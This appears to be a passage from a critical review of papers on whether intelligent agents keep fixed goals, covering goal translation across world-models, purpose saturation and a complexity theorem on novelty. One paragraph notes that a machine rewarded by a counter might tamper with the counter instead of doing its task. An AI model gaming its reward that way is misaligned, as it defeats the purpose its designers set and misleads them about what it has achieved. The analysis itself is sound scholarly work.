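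The argument depends on the ban on anchors. If anything that would hold a goal's meaning in place counts as a forbidden anchor, the conclusion adds little to the premises. The fourth step also infers "the goal cannot stay the same" from "the translation need not preserve the meaning", but some refinements don't change what a goal's terms mean. Learning more about the moon, for example, doesn't change what counts as a paperclip. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* ends with a weaker and more plausible conclusion, that intelligence and learning do not *guarantee* a fixed goal.

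Some fixed goals avoid the problem. Suppose a counter hangs on the workshop wall, and the machine's goal is to maximize the sum of the readings it sees. This goal refers to the machine's observations, so it keeps its meaning whatever model the machine adopts. AIXI's reward signal works in the same way. McFadzean might call the counter an anchor, but people can build one. However, the machine may find it easier to tamper with the counter than to make paperclips. It is difficult to give a machine a goal that is about the world itself and still has a clear meaning in every later model.

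Agents with changeable goals face this difficulty too. If a machine adopts the goal of making staples and later improves its model, it has to work out what now counts as a staple. It could drop the goal and choose a new one stated in terms of the new model. But if the new goal is meant to continue the old one, the machine has to solve the same translation problem as a fixed-goal agent.

McFadzean proposes two constraints on how agents may reinterpret their goals. The first forbids reinterpretations that make the agent's existing rules easier to satisfy. For example, a machine may not change "switch off the saw if a customer is inside" to "switch off the saw if a customer is inside and the moon is full". The second forbids reinterpretations that create new ambiguity, for example by treating two roles as interchangeable when the old rules distinguished them.

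McFadzean also claims that any criterion that does not imply both constraints leaves a loophole. This is almost true by definition, since such a criterion must allow some reinterpretation that violates one of the constraints. The paper appeared online in December 2025, lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, and reports no peer review.

### Purposes that run out

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fixity claim because it compares systems that keep their purposes with systems that revise them. It is a preprint, and five of its seven authors work at the company GaiaLogic.

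Hegelich and colleagues argue, in part, that fixed purposes *saturate*. In their model, an agent learns only from signals that its purposes make meaningful. They assume that more experience never lowers the best performance an agent can reach, and that performance has an upper limit. Performance therefore levels off as experience accumulates, and they conclude that further progress requires a change in the agent's purposes.

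An agent can stop improving because it has already succeeded, as a machine would if it turned every piece of available wire into a perfect paperclip. To support the claim that a fixed goal limits what an agent can accomplish, a rigorous argument would have to show that an agent with different goals could do better *at the same task*.

In their model, this could happen if the first agent ignored useful signals, and the model does make agents discard any signal that matters to a purpose they have rejected. A paperclip machine that had rejected making staples would therefore ignore everything about wire, because wire matters for staples too. A sensible fixed-goal agent has no reason to follow this rule. Hegelich and colleagues themselves note that withdrawing such a rejection can raise the ceiling without changing the agent's current purpose.

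Their main theorem concerns a series of formal systems that an agent builds one after another. Let Hₙ be the list of systems up to step *n*, and let K again be the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The key assumption, *persistent algorithmic novelty*, is that each new system contains a minimum amount of information that no short program could compute from the earlier ones. Under this assumption, no agent with a fixed description, a fixed computable rule for changing state and a fixed starting state can produce the series by itself.

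The proof compares two bounds:

K(H₀) + cn ≤ K(Hₙ) ≤ K(agent) + 2 log₂ n + constant.

The lower bound follows from the assumption, because each step adds at least *c* bits. The upper bound holds because anyone can reproduce the list by running the agent's program until it has built enough systems. That takes only the program, the starting state and the number *n*. If the agent's description is a million bits long and each step adds one bit, then, ignoring the constants, the two bounds conflict soon after the millionth step.

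This argument is sound, and it contradicts Azadi's claim that the history of an irreducible deterministic system gains a constant amount of incompressible information at every step. A short program can reproduce the whole history from the starting state and the number of steps.

The proof depends mainly on the assumption of persistent novelty. This assumption requires information that no program could generate, so it follows directly that no program can meet it alone. The proof does not involve purposes. "Fixed" describes the program and its starting state, so a program that revises its purposes by a computable rule is still fixed. Hegelich and colleagues accept that every physical system is fixed in this sense, and that a finite group of such systems is too.

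One proposed way around the theorem is to have groups of agents exchange information and store it in a shared memory with no size limit. The memory can keep the group from repeating itself, but the theorem still applies because it already allows unlimited memory. New information has to come from outside the program.

An agent with a fixed goal can produce novelty by tossing a coin. Suppose a paperclip maximiser uses Rosser's method to find an arithmetical statement that its current axioms can neither prove nor disprove. It tosses a coin to decide whether to add the statement or its negation as a new axiom, then repeats the process. If the original axioms are consistent, each new system will be too. Each toss adds about one unpredictable bit, which almost certainly satisfies a weaker version of the novelty assumption that Hegelich and colleagues say is enough for their theorem. This novelty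 may not be very useful, though, since about half of the new axioms would be false statements about whole numbers.

Hegelich and colleagues propose a more selective way to find new axioms. When an agent fails to settle a question, its attempted proof may have reduced the question to several simpler ones. If the original question is undecidable within the system, at least one of the simpler ones must be too, since otherwise their answers would settle the original. The agent can then explore two new systems, one adding a yes answer to that simpler question as an axiom and the other adding a no. It can't always tell in advance which questions are undecidable, so some of the systems it tries may be inconsistent. A paperclip maximiser could also use this method, since it changes the agent's axioms, not its goal.

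Their Proposition 3 has almost the form of the theorem schema. It compares two kinds of agent. The first accepts only changes that it can prove to be improvements, or only adjusts the weights of its existing values, and they prove that it stays in its original framework forever. The second has a trigger that makes it adopt a new framework whenever learning in the old one has nearly stopped. They prove that this agent moves through an endless series of frameworks, provided that a suitable next framework is always available.

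The task here is to leave the original framework, which the rules for the first kind of agent forbid. The result therefore fails the requirement that a task not refer to the agent's own code. The trigger is also a permanent, built-in instruction to create new purposes when the old ones run out. If we call that instruction a goal, the agent that succeeds also has a fixed goal.
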